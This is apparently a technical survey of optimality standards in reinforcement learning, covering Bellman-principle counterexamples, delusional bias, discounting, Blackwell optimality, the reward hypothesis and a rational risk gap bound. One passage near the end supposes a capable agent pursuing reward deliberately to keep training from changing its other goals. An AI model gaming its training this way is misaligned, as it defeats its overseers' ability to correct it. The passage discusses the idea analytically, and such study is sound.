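If an agent has more than one action, the set of policies with a given finite number of memory states is never closed, because a spliced policy may need extra memory to know when to switch. McGregor and colleagues construct a counterexample to Bellman's principle for such agents. In the version with two memory states, the agent observes 1 or 2 at random at each step and can take action 1, 2 or 3. It must start with action 3, or it can never succeed. After that, it must repeat its latest observation as its action to stay in the game. Each step in the game brings success with probability 1/2 if the latest observation was 1, and 1/4 if it was 2. If the agent takes action 3 again, it gets one last chance to succeed, with probability 1/2, and the game ends.

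With three memory states, the agent could start with action 3 and then repeat every observation until it succeeded. With two, it needs both states to tell the observations apart, so one of them also has to produce the opening action. The best such agent takes action 3 whenever it has just observed 1, and it succeeds 80% of the time. (McGregor and colleagues argue informally for taking action 3 after the less favourable observation, 2, but under their definitions this succeeds only 75% of the time. The counterexample works either way.)

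Another agent with two memory states repeats every observation, except that after observing 1 it takes action 3 with probability 1%. It starts in the same memory state, so it gets past the opening only 1% of the time. When it does, it succeeds 99.7% of the time. The best policy's continuation is therefore worse than another continuation that two memory states allow. The agent can't combine the reliable opening with the better continuation, because that would take a third state.

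Čermák and colleagues explain why the two standards still agree for agents that forget only their own actions. An agent with a deterministic plan can work out from the plan which actions it has taken, so it can follow any deterministic plan it could follow with perfect memory.

### When a policy is the only optimal one

McGregor and colleagues also prove that, if every policy is allowed, a policy is deterministic exactly when it is the unique optimal policy for some problem. For any deterministic policy, they construct an environment in which the agent has a 3/4 probability of success at each step until it first departs from the policy, and can never succeed afterwards. An agent that follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually, while any other policy has some chance of departing from it before the first success, and so of never succeeding.

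A randomised policy is a mixture of other policies, and its chance of success is the average of theirs. One of those policies must therefore do at least as well as the mixture, so the mixture can't be uniquely optimal. If a randomised policy strictly beats every deterministic one, as in the absent-minded driver problem, then either the agent can't use some deterministic policies or the environment responds to the policy itself.

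The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025), adds that we can interpret every system as pursuing a goal optimally, if only trivially. For example, every policy is optimal in an environment where success is impossible.

### Best actions that fit no single policy

A learning agent usually can't store a separate value for every state and action. Instead, it uses function approximation, calculating all its value estimates from a limited set of adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. Changing one of these numbers changes the agent's choices in many states, so the best action in one state may be incompatible with the best action in another.

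*Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) gives an example with four states in a row. The agent starts in the first and can advance or quit. Advancing moves it to the next state, and advancing from the fourth earns 2 and ends the episode. Quitting ends the episode with no reward, except in the first state, where it earns 0.3 and has a 10% chance of taking the agent to the fourth state. There is no discounting, so an agent free to use any policy should always advance and earn 2.

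This agent calculates its estimates from two numbers, θ₁ and θ₂:

| State | Estimate for advancing | Estimate for quitting |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8θ₁ | θ₂ |
| Second | 0.8θ₁ | 0 |
| Third | −θ₁ | 0 |
| Fourth | −θ₁ | θ₂ |

The agent always takes the action with the higher estimate. To advance from the second state it needs a positive θ₁, and to advance from the third it needs a negative one. It can do either but not both, so the set of policies it can use is not closed under splicing. Its best policy is to quit in the first state and advance if it lands in the fourth, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

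Under the unrestricted Q*, quitting in the first state has a loss of 1.5, but if the agent advanced instead, it would never get past the third state and would earn nothing.

Q-learning doesn't find the best available policy either. When Lu and colleagues have the agent explore at random half the time, its estimates settle at values that make it quit in both the first and the fourth state, which earns only 0.3. Each update assumes the agent will take the best-looking action in the next state, even if no single setting of θ₁ allows all the assumed actions. A high estimate for advancing from the third state raises the target for the second. Moving towards that target increases θ₁, which lowers the third-state estimate that raised the target. Lu and colleagues call this error delusional bias.

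A larger network doesn't remove the problem in principle, because any network of fixed size has some set of choices it can't make together. Lu and colleagues instead record which parameter settings allow the later actions that each value estimate depends on. Their algorithm discards combinations of choices that no setting allows. They prove that it finds the best available policy if it can store the values in a table and check whether a set of choices is compatible.

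Exact checks are impractical for deep networks. *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi et al., 2020) instead penalises the network for valuing any other action in a state more highly than the one an earlier update assumed. The full method also searches among several networks that commit to different actions. It improved Q-learning on a variety of Atari games, sometimes dramatically, so the bias also matters outside small constructed examples.

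### States the policy never reaches

If p is zero, the second assumption fails and an optimal policy may do anything at h. For example, if stopping at A earned 12 instead of 5, an optimal policy would stop there, and changing its action at B to care would add 0 × 10 = 0 to its expected reward.

Game theorists face a similar problem with threats. Suppose a firm threatens a ruinous price war if a competitor enters its market. Fighting would be a mistake if the competitor did enter, but if the competitor believes the threat and stays out, the firm never has to fight. Reinhard Selten's concept of subgame perfection rules out such threats by requiring the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Unlike the firm, which benefits from its threat, a single agent in an MDP gains nothing from being disposed to act carelessly at B.

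The corresponding fix for a single agent is to require its policy to be optimal from every state, as the textbook definition does. A designer could also give every action a small minimum probability, so that the agent sometimes reaches B by accident. If it reaches B 1% of the time, carelessness there lowers its expected return by 0.1, so the best allowed policy is careless there only as often as the minimum probability requires.

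McGregor and colleagues find that, because of this gap, an environment can have a single best policy only if every observation remains possible while the agent follows that policy. Otherwise, a policy that differed only in its response to an impossible observation would do equally well.

A weaker form of the problem remains when p is small but positive. If a policy's regret is δ and there is no discounting, the splicing equation implies that its continuation at h can fall short of the best one by as much as δ/p. A policy with a regret of 0.01 could therefore fall short by 10 in a state it reaches once in a thousand episodes.

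### Problems with no optimal policy

The first assumption can fail when acting later always earns more. Suppose an agent earns n/(n+1), without discounting, if it stops at step n, and nothing if it never stops. Stopping at step 1 earns 1/2, and stopping at step 99 earns 0.99. Whatever step the agent chooses, it would earn more by stopping one step later, so no policy is optimal.

Judging single actions by Q* fails here. The agent can get as close to 1 as it likes by waiting long enough, so the highest value it can approach is always 1. If we use this limit as the value of waiting, waiting has zero loss at every step, while stopping always has a positive loss. An agent that takes only zero-loss actions therefore waits forever and earns 0, the worst possible result. The losses no longer add up to the regret, because that calculation relied on the remaining value falling to zero by the end.

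A deadline or discounting solves the problem. With a deadline, the agent should stop at the last permitted step. With discounting, if γ is 0.9 and the reward for stopping at step n is multiplied by γⁿ⁻¹, the agent should stop at step 3, for a discounted reward of 0.61. Without either, the designer can settle for a policy that is good enough, such as stopping at step 99, which comes within 0.01 of the limit. The final action then has a small loss that the agent could have reduced by waiting.

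### Preferences that change with time

The fifth assumption requires that the agent's ranking of future rewards not change as time passes. Suppose an agent gives a reward a weight of 1 if it comes today, 1/2 if tomorrow and 1/3 the day after, and it can have either 5 on day one or 8 on day two. On day zero it prefers the 8, which is worth about 2.67 to it, over the 5, which is worth 2.5. On day one its preference reverses, because the 5 is now worth 5 and the 8 is worth only 4, so the agent violates the assumption.

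| Viewed from | Value of 5 on day one | Value of 8 on day two |
|---|---|---|
| Day zero | 5 × 1/2 = 2.5 | 8 × 1/3 = 2.67 |
| Day one | 5 × 1 = 5 | 8 × 1/2 = 4 |

On day zero, the best policy is to wait for the 8, but on day one, the best action is to take the 5. Changing the policy to take the 5 makes it look better on day one but worse on day zero, so the proof fails.

These weights are an example of hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward after t days a weight of 1/(1 + κt), here with κ = 1. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) mention hyperbolic discounting but set it aside because it lacks some useful mathematical properties of the usual geometric discounting.

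Geometric discounting keeps the ranking fixed. With weights γᵗ, the agent compares 5γ with 8γ² on day zero, and 5 with 8γ on day one. The second comparison is the first divided by γ, so the agent prefers to wait on both days if γ is above 5/8. If weights depend only on the delay, only geometric discounting keeps the ranking fixed for every pair of rewards, because each extra day must multiply the weight by the same factor, γ.

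Weights can also depend on the calendar date. If the agent gives day one a weight of 1/2 and day two a weight of 1/3, and keeps those weights when day one arrives, it still prefers the 8. In effect, the agent judges every later choice by its preferences on day zero.

An agent whose preferences change could instead plan around its later choices, like McClennen's sophisticated agent. On day zero, it would expect to take the 5 and would value its prospects at 2.5. It would therefore give up as much as 0.17 of immediate reward for a device that forced it to wait. Calling its choice on day one a mistake gives priority to its day-zero preferences, and the reward amounts alone don't justify that.

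### When wasted steps cost nothing

For a task that never ends, one can avoid choosing a discount factor by maximising the average reward per step over the long run. But this average is unaffected by any return the agent collects in a finite time, as Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) note in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, so the sixth assumption fails.

Suppose an agent can wait for a reward of 0 or start a machine that pays 1 at every step from then on. The long-run average reward is 1 whether the agent starts the machine immediately or waits a million steps first. Both policies are optimal by this standard, even though the one that waits makes a million pointless choices. Waiting forever gives an average of 0, although postponing the start by one more step never lowers the average.

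*A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) gives an example in which every policy that depends only on the current state has the same average reward, −1. One action is still better because it earns more reward before the long-run pattern begins. Discounting identifies that action only if the discount factor γ is above 10/11, but if γ is very close to 1, a computer with finite precision may no longer detect the difference.

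One fix is to compare policies with the same average by their bias. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) defines the bias as the expected sum of the differences between each reward and the policy's long-run average. An agent that starts the machine immediately has a bias of 0, and one that waits three steps first has a bias of −3. But if an agent receives only a single reward of 1, bias doesn't distinguish receiving it today from receiving it tomorrow, because the average is 0 and the bias is 1 in both cases.

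Blackwell optimality, which David Blackwell introduced in 1962, settles this case too. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if, for some γ₀ below 1, it is optimal for every discount factor γ between γ₀ and 1. The reward is worth 1 today and γ tomorrow, so taking it today is better for every γ below 1.

Dewanto and Gallagher describe a sequence of standards, due to Arthur Veinott, that connects the three ideas. A policy π* is n-discount optimal if, for every other policy π and every starting state,

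lim (1 − γ)⁻ⁿ [V(π*) − V(π)] ≥ 0 as γ approaches 1

This is the average-reward standard when n = −1 and the bias standard when n = 0. Starting the machine immediately is worth 1 + γ + γ² more than waiting three steps, and this difference approaches 3 as γ approaches 1. At n = −1 the difference is multiplied by 1 − γ, so its limit is 0 and the average-reward standard does not distinguish the two choices, but at n = 0 the limit is 3. The difference between taking the reward today and taking it tomorrow is 1 − γ, which has a limit of 0 at n = 0. At n = 1 it is divided by 1 − γ, so the limit is 1. Veinott showed that once n equals the number of states, the standard is equivalent to Blackwell optimality.

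Every finite MDP has a Blackwell-optimal policy, and Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the proof. For a fixed policy and starting state, the value is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ. The difference between two policies' values is therefore either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many. There are finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, so beyond some γ below 1, their order by value stops changing. A policy that is optimal at some γ above this point remains optimal as γ approaches 1.

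In Sutton and Barto's exercise, where the agent goes left for a reward of 1 now or right for 2 later, going right is optimal for every γ above 0.5, so it is Blackwell-optimal. A problem that isn't finite may have no Blackwell-optimal policy. In the stopping problem, the best step to stop at is 3 when γ is 0.9 and 31 when γ is 0.999, and no policy is Blackwell-optimal because the best step keeps getting later as γ approaches 1.

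A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the best possible average reward. It is optimal under ordinary discounting from every state, so the splicing proof shows that each of its actions has the highest Q* for every discount factor close enough to 1, even in states it never reaches.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to language models that earn a reward for reaching a correct answer. Without discounting, two models with the same accuracy are equally good, however long they reason. Blackwell optimality favours the one that reasons for fewer steps, but it never favours a less accurate model for being shorter. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time after 1,000 steps and another is right 80% of the time after 200. The second is better if γ is below about 0.99985, but the first is better for every γ closer to 1. A third model that was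 right 90% of the time after 600 steps would beat the first at every γ between 0 and 1.

### Assumptions, failures and repairs

| Assumption | What can happen without it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Some policy is optimal | Waiting always looks better, but waiting forever earns nothing | Set a deadline, discount, or accept a policy close to the limit |
| The agent reaches the history | An optimal policy may do anything there | Require optimality from every state, or give every action a minimum probability |
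| The agent may use the spliced policy | With too little memory or a limited network, the best continuation may not fit the rest of the policy | Add memory or capacity, or compare only policies the agent can use |
| A later change affects nothing earlier | In Newcomblike problems, a better action can belong to a worse policy | Compare the returns of whole policies |
| Continuations keep their order over time | The agent plans to wait for 8, then takes 5 | Use geometric discounting or weights fixed by date |
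| A later gain raises the policy's value | Under average reward, finitely many wasted steps cost nothing | Require Blackwell optimality |

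## Whether expected reward is the right thing to maximise

Under every standard so far, including Blackwell optimality, we take the rewards as given and judge how well the agent collects them. Decision theory gives a reason to maximise expected utility, but a reward signal may not measure utility.

Suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed reward of 40 and a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 100. If these rewards are utilities, the gamble has an expected utility of 50, so choosing the guaranteed 40 means an expected loss of 10. If the agent's utility is instead the square root of the reward, the gamble has an expected utility of 5 and the guaranteed 40 has a utility of about 6.3, so the agent should take the 40. The rational action therefore depends on how utility relates to reward, even in the same environment.

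### What the utility axioms justify

The usual argument for maximising expected utility comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply it to agents whose outcomes are histories of observations and actions. The agent compares lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories, and its preferences must satisfy four axioms:

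1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a mixture of A and C is at least as good as the same mixture of B and C.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

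Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The function is unique except that we may multiply it by a positive number and add a constant. Here the probabilities are given and the utilities are derived, whereas Sunehag and Hutter took the rewards as given and derived probabilities.

The theorem does not restrict how u relates to money, points or any other signal. The square-root agent and the agent that takes the gamble both satisfy all four axioms. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the grammar of a language. On their account, a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it encodes. A designer who writes down 0, 40 and 100 as rewards has therefore committed the agent to the gamble, perhaps without noticing.

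The axioms allow an agent to dislike risk, but only in some ways. In a problem from Maurice Allais, a person first chooses between a certain $1 million and a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The person then chooses between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so the independence axiom requires the same preference in both, and no utility function fits the common pattern.

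Bowling and colleagues respond to such evidence by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it. Someone may have a goal that satisfies the axioms but pursue it badly. This response works if people regard their Allais choices as errors, but some people stand by those choices.

### From utility to a sum of rewards

An expected utility over whole histories is not yet a sum of rewards. There is an easy way to turn it into one, which is to pay the agent at each step the amount by which that step changes the utility of its history:

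r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the final history, so the four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on everything that has happened. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues show that a Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference.

Let t·A be the lottery A with the step t placed in front of it. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires that

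u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

A first step may shrink the difference between two futures by a factor γ(t), but the factor can't depend on which futures they are. If we let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t alone, we get

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

This is the recursive form of a discounted return. The theorem states that preferences over lotteries on finite histories satisfy the five axioms if and only if such a representation exists, with a reward r(t) and a discount factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 that depend only on the step. The rewards are unique up to a positive scale factor, so a loss that is twice as large as another remains twice as large on every permitted scale. Adding 1 to every reward can change the agent's preferences by giving it a reason to prolong its task.

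The square-root agent violates the fifth axiom, which allows a first step to reduce or remove the difference between two options but not to reverse it. Starting with nothing, the agent prefers the certain 40 to the gamble. If it first receives 900, the certain 40 gives it a value of √940, or 30.7, while the gamble gives an average of 30.8, so it prefers the gamble.

Bowling and colleagues present their theorem as settling the reward hypothesis, not proving it. They interpret goals as preferences over histories, and count one policy as at least as good as another if the histories it produces are at least as good at every length beyond some point. Under that interpretation, Markov rewards can express exactly the goals that satisfy the five axioms.

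### A discount factor for each action

This theorem allows the discount factor to vary from step to step. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown that a constant one is hard to justify. He starts from preferences over prospects, which are pairs of a state and the policy the agent will follow from it, and adds three axioms to the usual four. First, the agent is indifferent between policies that produce the same process from its state. Second, it ranks plans the same way just before an action as just after it, which rules out agents that plan to wait for the 8 and then take the 5. Third, as the agent follows a policy for more and more steps before switching to another, the utility approaches that of never switching.

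The second of these additions does most of the work. If the agent ranks its plans identically before and after an action, its utilities at the two moments can differ only in their zero point and their unit. The shift in the zero point is the reward, and the change of unit is the discount factor:

U(s,aΠ) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) E[U(s′,Π)]

Here aΠ means taking action a and then following policy Π. The factor Γ(s,a) is positive and may differ between actions. It may exceed 1 for some actions, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. Two economists had earlier derived an upper limit of 1 by imagining the same step repeated forever. Pitis answers that such a sequence may be impossible, as with playing the pawn move e4 forever in chess, and that there is no need to know how much an agent would value it.

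Every MDP with a fixed discount factor γ below 1 satisfies the seven axioms, but some preferences that satisfy them fit no such MDP. In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along one of three paths on a cliff and can jump down a level but not climb back. It assigns utilities of 100 to the low path, 0 to the middle one and 50 to the high one. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and four mixed routes give the low path a utility of −30 and the middle one −20, which reverses their order. Pitis shows that the same reversal occurs for every fixed γ below 1.

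He also proves that, for any preferences that satisfy his axioms and have an optimal policy, and for any fixed γ below 1, exactly one reward function still reproduces the optimal values, including Q*. The values of other policies may be wrong. The stop-or-go problem, which ends after two decisions, shows the same effect with γ = 1. Suppose the designer values going on at 5 plus half of what the agent earns at B. To give the right Q*, the reward for going on must be 10 − 10 = 0, as in the original problem.

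| Behaviour | Designer's utility | Return under the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 5 | 5 |
| Go on, then careful | 10 | 10 |
| Go on, then careful 30% of the time | 6.5 | 3 |
| Go on, then careless | 5 | 0 |

Someone who judges actions by Q* won't notice the difference, because each action has the same loss in both columns. But judging by Qπ means telling the agent that is careful 30% of the time to stop, although the designer would want it to go on. So a simplified reward is least reliable for agents that are far from optimal.

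### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

One can also fix an environment and look for goals that no reward produces in it, rather than ask which axioms a goal must satisfy. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if all of them are optimal from the starting state and every other policy is worse. The paper covers finite environments, deterministic policies and deterministic Markov rewards. Its central theorem is that, for each kind of task, some environment has a task that no reward function expresses. Abel and Ho later restate the theorem informally as if every environment had an inexpressible set of policies, which is too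 strong, because in an environment with only one policy, any reward expresses the only possible set.

No reward can express the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. The same is true of a smaller task with two states and two actions, where the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. By the splicing proof, if both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions have the highest Q* in both states, so a policy that takes the same action in both states is optimal too.

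Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to their fifth axiom, because the value of the second action depends on the first. They explain another of the 2021 examples differently. In that example, the one acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that neither reaches. The two policies produce identical histories, so under Bowling and colleagues' interpretation neither could be better than the other for any goal.

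Inexpressible tasks also occur among randomly chosen ones. Abel and colleagues tested small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, rewards could express some of the sets but not all. The researchers also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none.

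One experiment tested a designed reward in a grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The acceptable policies were very cautious and never steered towards the fire. An agent trained on the designed reward quickly learned one of them. The usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led to slightly different behaviour, so an agent that maximised it perfectly would still not have done what the designer wanted.

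### The criticism in *Three Dogmas*

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the reward hypothesis as the field's third dogma, though they concede that it hardly counts as one. They ask designers to recognise that a goal expressed as a Markov reward must satisfy all five axioms, and to consider other ways of describing goals, but they do not want researchers to abandon the hypothesis.

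The main example concerns completeness. Some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable at all, and it is unclear what common unit could measure both a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. Incomparability differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and a banana will choose the apple if it comes with a penny, but adding a penny to one option will not settle a choice between happiness and justice.

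Deciding what an agent should do in one case does not establish a ranking of all cases, so a defender of maximising expected reward cannot justify such a ranking just by pointing out that the agent has to do something and its designer must decide what. If two options are incomparable, choosing either is permissible, and a reward function that gives one of them a loss of 3 wrongly counts choosing it as a mistake.

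*Three Dogmas* also objects that independence excludes risk-sensitive objectives, citing Allais. Independence does exclude the Allais pattern, but it doesn't exclude risk aversion in general, since the square-root agent is risk-averse and satisfies independence.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, develop both objections for living things. They argue that completeness fails because evolution produces species in different niches, and no single ordering ranks those species. This is weak evidence about the goals of any one agent, because a grasshopper could have complete preferences over its own options even though nobody can rank grass against grasshoppers.

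Their argument about independence is better. They accept that having several drives does not refute the reward hypothesis, because a fixed formula can combine the drives, and the state can include whatever changes their weights. The difficulty comes from drives that act as limits. Bowling and colleagues had already shown that goals that constrain an expected total can violate both independence and continuity.

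Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its average risk of injury at or below 5%:

| Option | Food | Risk of injury |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby bush | 4 | 5% |
| Distant field | 10 | 10% |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0% |

The bush is better than the field, because the field breaks the limit. But if the animal stays at home half the time, visiting the bush the other half yields 2 units of food on average, while visiting the field yields 5 at a risk of exactly 5%, which is within the limit, so the field becomes better. The best policy is to visit the field half the time. If the animal's reward were its food minus 1 for each percentage point of risk, the field and home would both be worth 0, and every mixture of the two would be optimal, including always visiting the field. No reward can make the even mixture the only optimal policy, because a mixture's expected reward is never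 higher than that of its best part.

One can still question whether this goal is reasonable. An animal that visits the field today runs a 10% risk today, even if it would have stayed away had the coin landed the other way. But designers do impose limits on averages, such as average emissions or failure rates, and an agent that respects such a limit is not obviously irrational.

### When having a choice is itself worth something

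Many training methods depart from maximising expected reward by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards random behaviour. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that this bonus violates independence. Independence requires the value of a state to be the average of its actions' values, weighted by how often the agent takes them, but the bonus raises the state's value above that average.

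Suppose an agent follows the softmax rule with an inverse temperature of 2. If its only action is worth 1, its state is worth 1. If it gains a second action worth 0, it will take that action 12% of the time, and without an entropy bonus the value of the state falls to 0.88. The bonus adds 0.18, so with it the second action raises the value of the state to 1.06.

Pitis resolves the conflict by applying independence only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own choices. He requires instead that the relative probability of choosing two actions depend only on the difference between their values, and that the probability of choosing an action depend only on how much value the agent would lose without it. The agent must also be more likely to choose better actions, and improving an option must never lower the value of the state. With at least three actions and discount factors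 below 1, the agent meets these conditions if and only if it uses the softmax rule and values its states with the entropy bonus.

Pitis interprets the bonus as the value of being able to choose, and calls the condition about lost value a strong assumption that much of the proof depends on. The results are odd when actions are redundant. For the same agent, a state with two identical buttons worth 4.8 each has a value of 5.15, so the agent would prefer it to a certain 5 and lose 0.2 in reward. Pitis warns that the conditions are unsuitable for similar actions, and treats the bonus as a design decision.

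### What a richer state can absorb

Defenders of the reward hypothesis answer many of these examples by putting more into the state or the reward. David Silver and three colleagues claim that a single reward signal can represent combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes this claim and disputes it.

The answer works well for the square-root agent. We add its running total to the state and give it a reward equal to each increase in the square root of that total. Gaining 100 then earns a reward of 10 if the agent starts with nothing and about 1.6 if it starts with 900. For the task of always moving in the same direction, the state can include the direction of the first move. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines, which base rewards on a small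 memory of past events, can express an ordering like that of the two-state task.

But even when an agent's state includes such a running total, some preferences can't be expressed as maximising expected return. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves that, for these agents, no choice of rewards can reduce an objective to expected return unless the objective is an expected utility and also satisfies a condition on discounting related to the fifth axiom.

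A penalty on variance is one objective that fails. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to add 0 or 1. Suppose its objective is the mean of the total minus three times the variance. Its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues say that adding to the state overcomes the problem, and if the state records the first reward, we can indeed reward this policy. The full ranking is another matter:

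| What the agent adds after receiving 1 (it always adds 1 after 0) | Mean | Variance | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 or 1 with equal chance | 1.25 | 0.1875 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The random policy ranks below both of the policies it mixes, but any reward would give it a value between theirs. Adding information to the state can reproduce the best behaviour, but not the penalty.

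Even where the method works, an agent whose reward depends on its entire history may never meet the same situation twice, so it can't learn from repetition. With two observations and two actions, there are over a million possible histories after ten steps. Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded agent may not even be able to compute its reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead does without rewards and defines an optimal policy by the expected utility of its histories, but this gives up the simple step-by-step calculation that makes Markov rewards convenient.

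The method can also make the reward hypothesis trivial. If the reward may depend on the whole history, then for any deterministic policy, however foolish, we can choose a reward that makes it optimal. We therefore have to fix what the state may contain before we look at the behaviour, just as we have to fix the limits on computation.

### The reward in training and the agent's own goal

So far the reward has represented what someone wants, but in training it also helps the agent to learn. Abel and colleagues, following Jonathan Sorg, distinguish reward that defines a task from reward that serves as "bread crumbs" for the learning agent, and they study only the first.

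The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes how an agent thinks, and that whether the agent then values reward is a separate, factual question. When an action leads to more reward than usual, many algorithms adjust the network's weights to make that action more likely in similar situations. The finished network need not receive the reward as an input, represent it or seek it. Turner expected that trained agents would generally not come to value reward above everything else.

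Suppose designers train the can-collecting robot by giving it a reward of 1 for each can it puts in the recycling bin, and that during training the bin always stands by the door. A network that learned to take cans to the bin would get the same reward as one that learned to take them to the door, so training wouldn't favour either one. After training, someone moves the bin to the window. A robot that still takes its cans to the door has a loss of 1 per can by the training reward, but no loss by its own goal if that goal is to bring cans to the door.

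One reply is that the argument applies less well to some agent designs. A Q-learning agent estimates future reward and chooses the action with the highest estimate, so reward is more than a tool for adjusting the agent. But it maximises its own estimates, which can be wrong wherever its training did not test them.

Another reply is that sufficiently varied training favours agents that track reward. If the designers had moved the bin around, the robot that went to the door would have lost reward, and training would have changed it. Varied training brings the robot's goal closer to what is rewarded, but it corrects only the mismatches that show up during training. It also does not show that the robot values reward for its own sake, since a robot that wanted cans in the bin would earn just as much reward.

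A capable agent might also learn how its training works and pursue reward deliberately, either for its own sake or to keep training from changing its other goals. Turner's argument allows for this, since it is only that an agent trained on a reward doesn't necessarily want that reward. Hamidi and Deacon describe a similar gap in biology, where selection depends on survival and replication, while organisms themselves regulate their temperature, acidity and salt balance.

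We also need evidence for the robot's goal beyond the behaviour the goal is supposed to explain. Abel and Ho describe a test in which researchers teach a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. The researchers conclude that the rat was pursuing a goal if it stops going to the old place after little further training, and that it was following a habit if it keeps going. We could similarly block the robot's usual route. If it finds another way to the door, we have some reason to say that it wants to get there. If it keeps driving into the obstacle, its action is a mistake, judged by either the training reward or any goal of reaching the door.

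## What tests on trained agents show

To measure how rational a trained agent is, researchers must choose a goal to judge it by. The simplest choice is the reward used in training. Qian and colleagues use this reward to test whether an agent loses as much in deployment as it appeared to lose in training. Other researchers measure how strongly an agent pursues a goal, which is a different question.

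### The rational risk gap

The rational risk gap is the absolute difference between two totals that Qian and colleagues calculate for a trained policy. The first is the sum of the policy's expected losses in deployment, which equals its regret there if the agent may use any policy. For the second, they use the training environment's Q* to calculate what the trained policy would lose in each state the agent visited during T training episodes, then add up the losses over the H steps of each episode and average over the episodes.

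The gap has two sources. The extrinsic part comes from differences between the training and deployment environments. Suppose an agent learns Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking task in a training environment that replaces one action in ten with a random one. The best path in training stays one row away from the edge and takes 15 steps. If deployment has no random actions, the 13-step path along the edge is better, so an agent that learned its training environment perfectly gets 2 less reward in deployment than it could have.

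The intrinsic part would remain even if the two environments were identical. It arises because the agent learned from a limited number of episodes, and because its policy changed while it was collecting them.

Qian and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is no larger than the sum of five terms:

| Term | What it measures | Does it shrink with more episodes? |
|---|---|---|
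| 2LₛH × W(starting states) | Distance between the starting states in training and deployment | No |
| 2H²Lₛ(Lₚ + 1) × W(transitions) | Distance between the transition probabilities | No |
| 2LπH√(2 log A) | How far the policy may move during training | No |
| 4 × complexity, summed over steps | How easily the agent's value functions could fit random noise | Usually |
| 6H²√(log(4H/δ)/(2T)) | Chance variation in a sample of T episodes | Yes |

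Here A is the number of actions and W is the Wasserstein distance. Lₛ limits how much values differ between nearby states, Lₚ limits how quickly a difference in transition probabilities spreads to the states the agent visits, and Lπ limits how much a change of policy can alter the average value of those states. The complexity term uses empirical Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how closely the best function in a class can match random plus or minus signs assigned to the visited states. A class that can match random signs can also fit the training episodes by accident.

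The two distance terms limit the extrinsic gap and the other three limit the intrinsic gap. If the reward at each step can also differ by up to φ between training and deployment, the bound grows by H(H + 1)φ.

### How much the bound rules out

The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, which alone limits the gap. An action can't lose more reward than the number of steps left. In an episode of H steps, neither total can therefore exceed H + (H − 1) + … + 1 = H(H + 1)/2, so the gap can't either. For 13 steps, this cap is 91.

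With 13 steps, four actions, 5,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the sampling term is 27 and the policy term is 43 times Lπ. If Lπ is 1.5, the two terms alone add up to more than 91, so the bound rules out nothing, even when training and deployment are identical. Lπ is at least 1.5 whenever two policies can reach, at the same step, states whose average values differ by 1.5.

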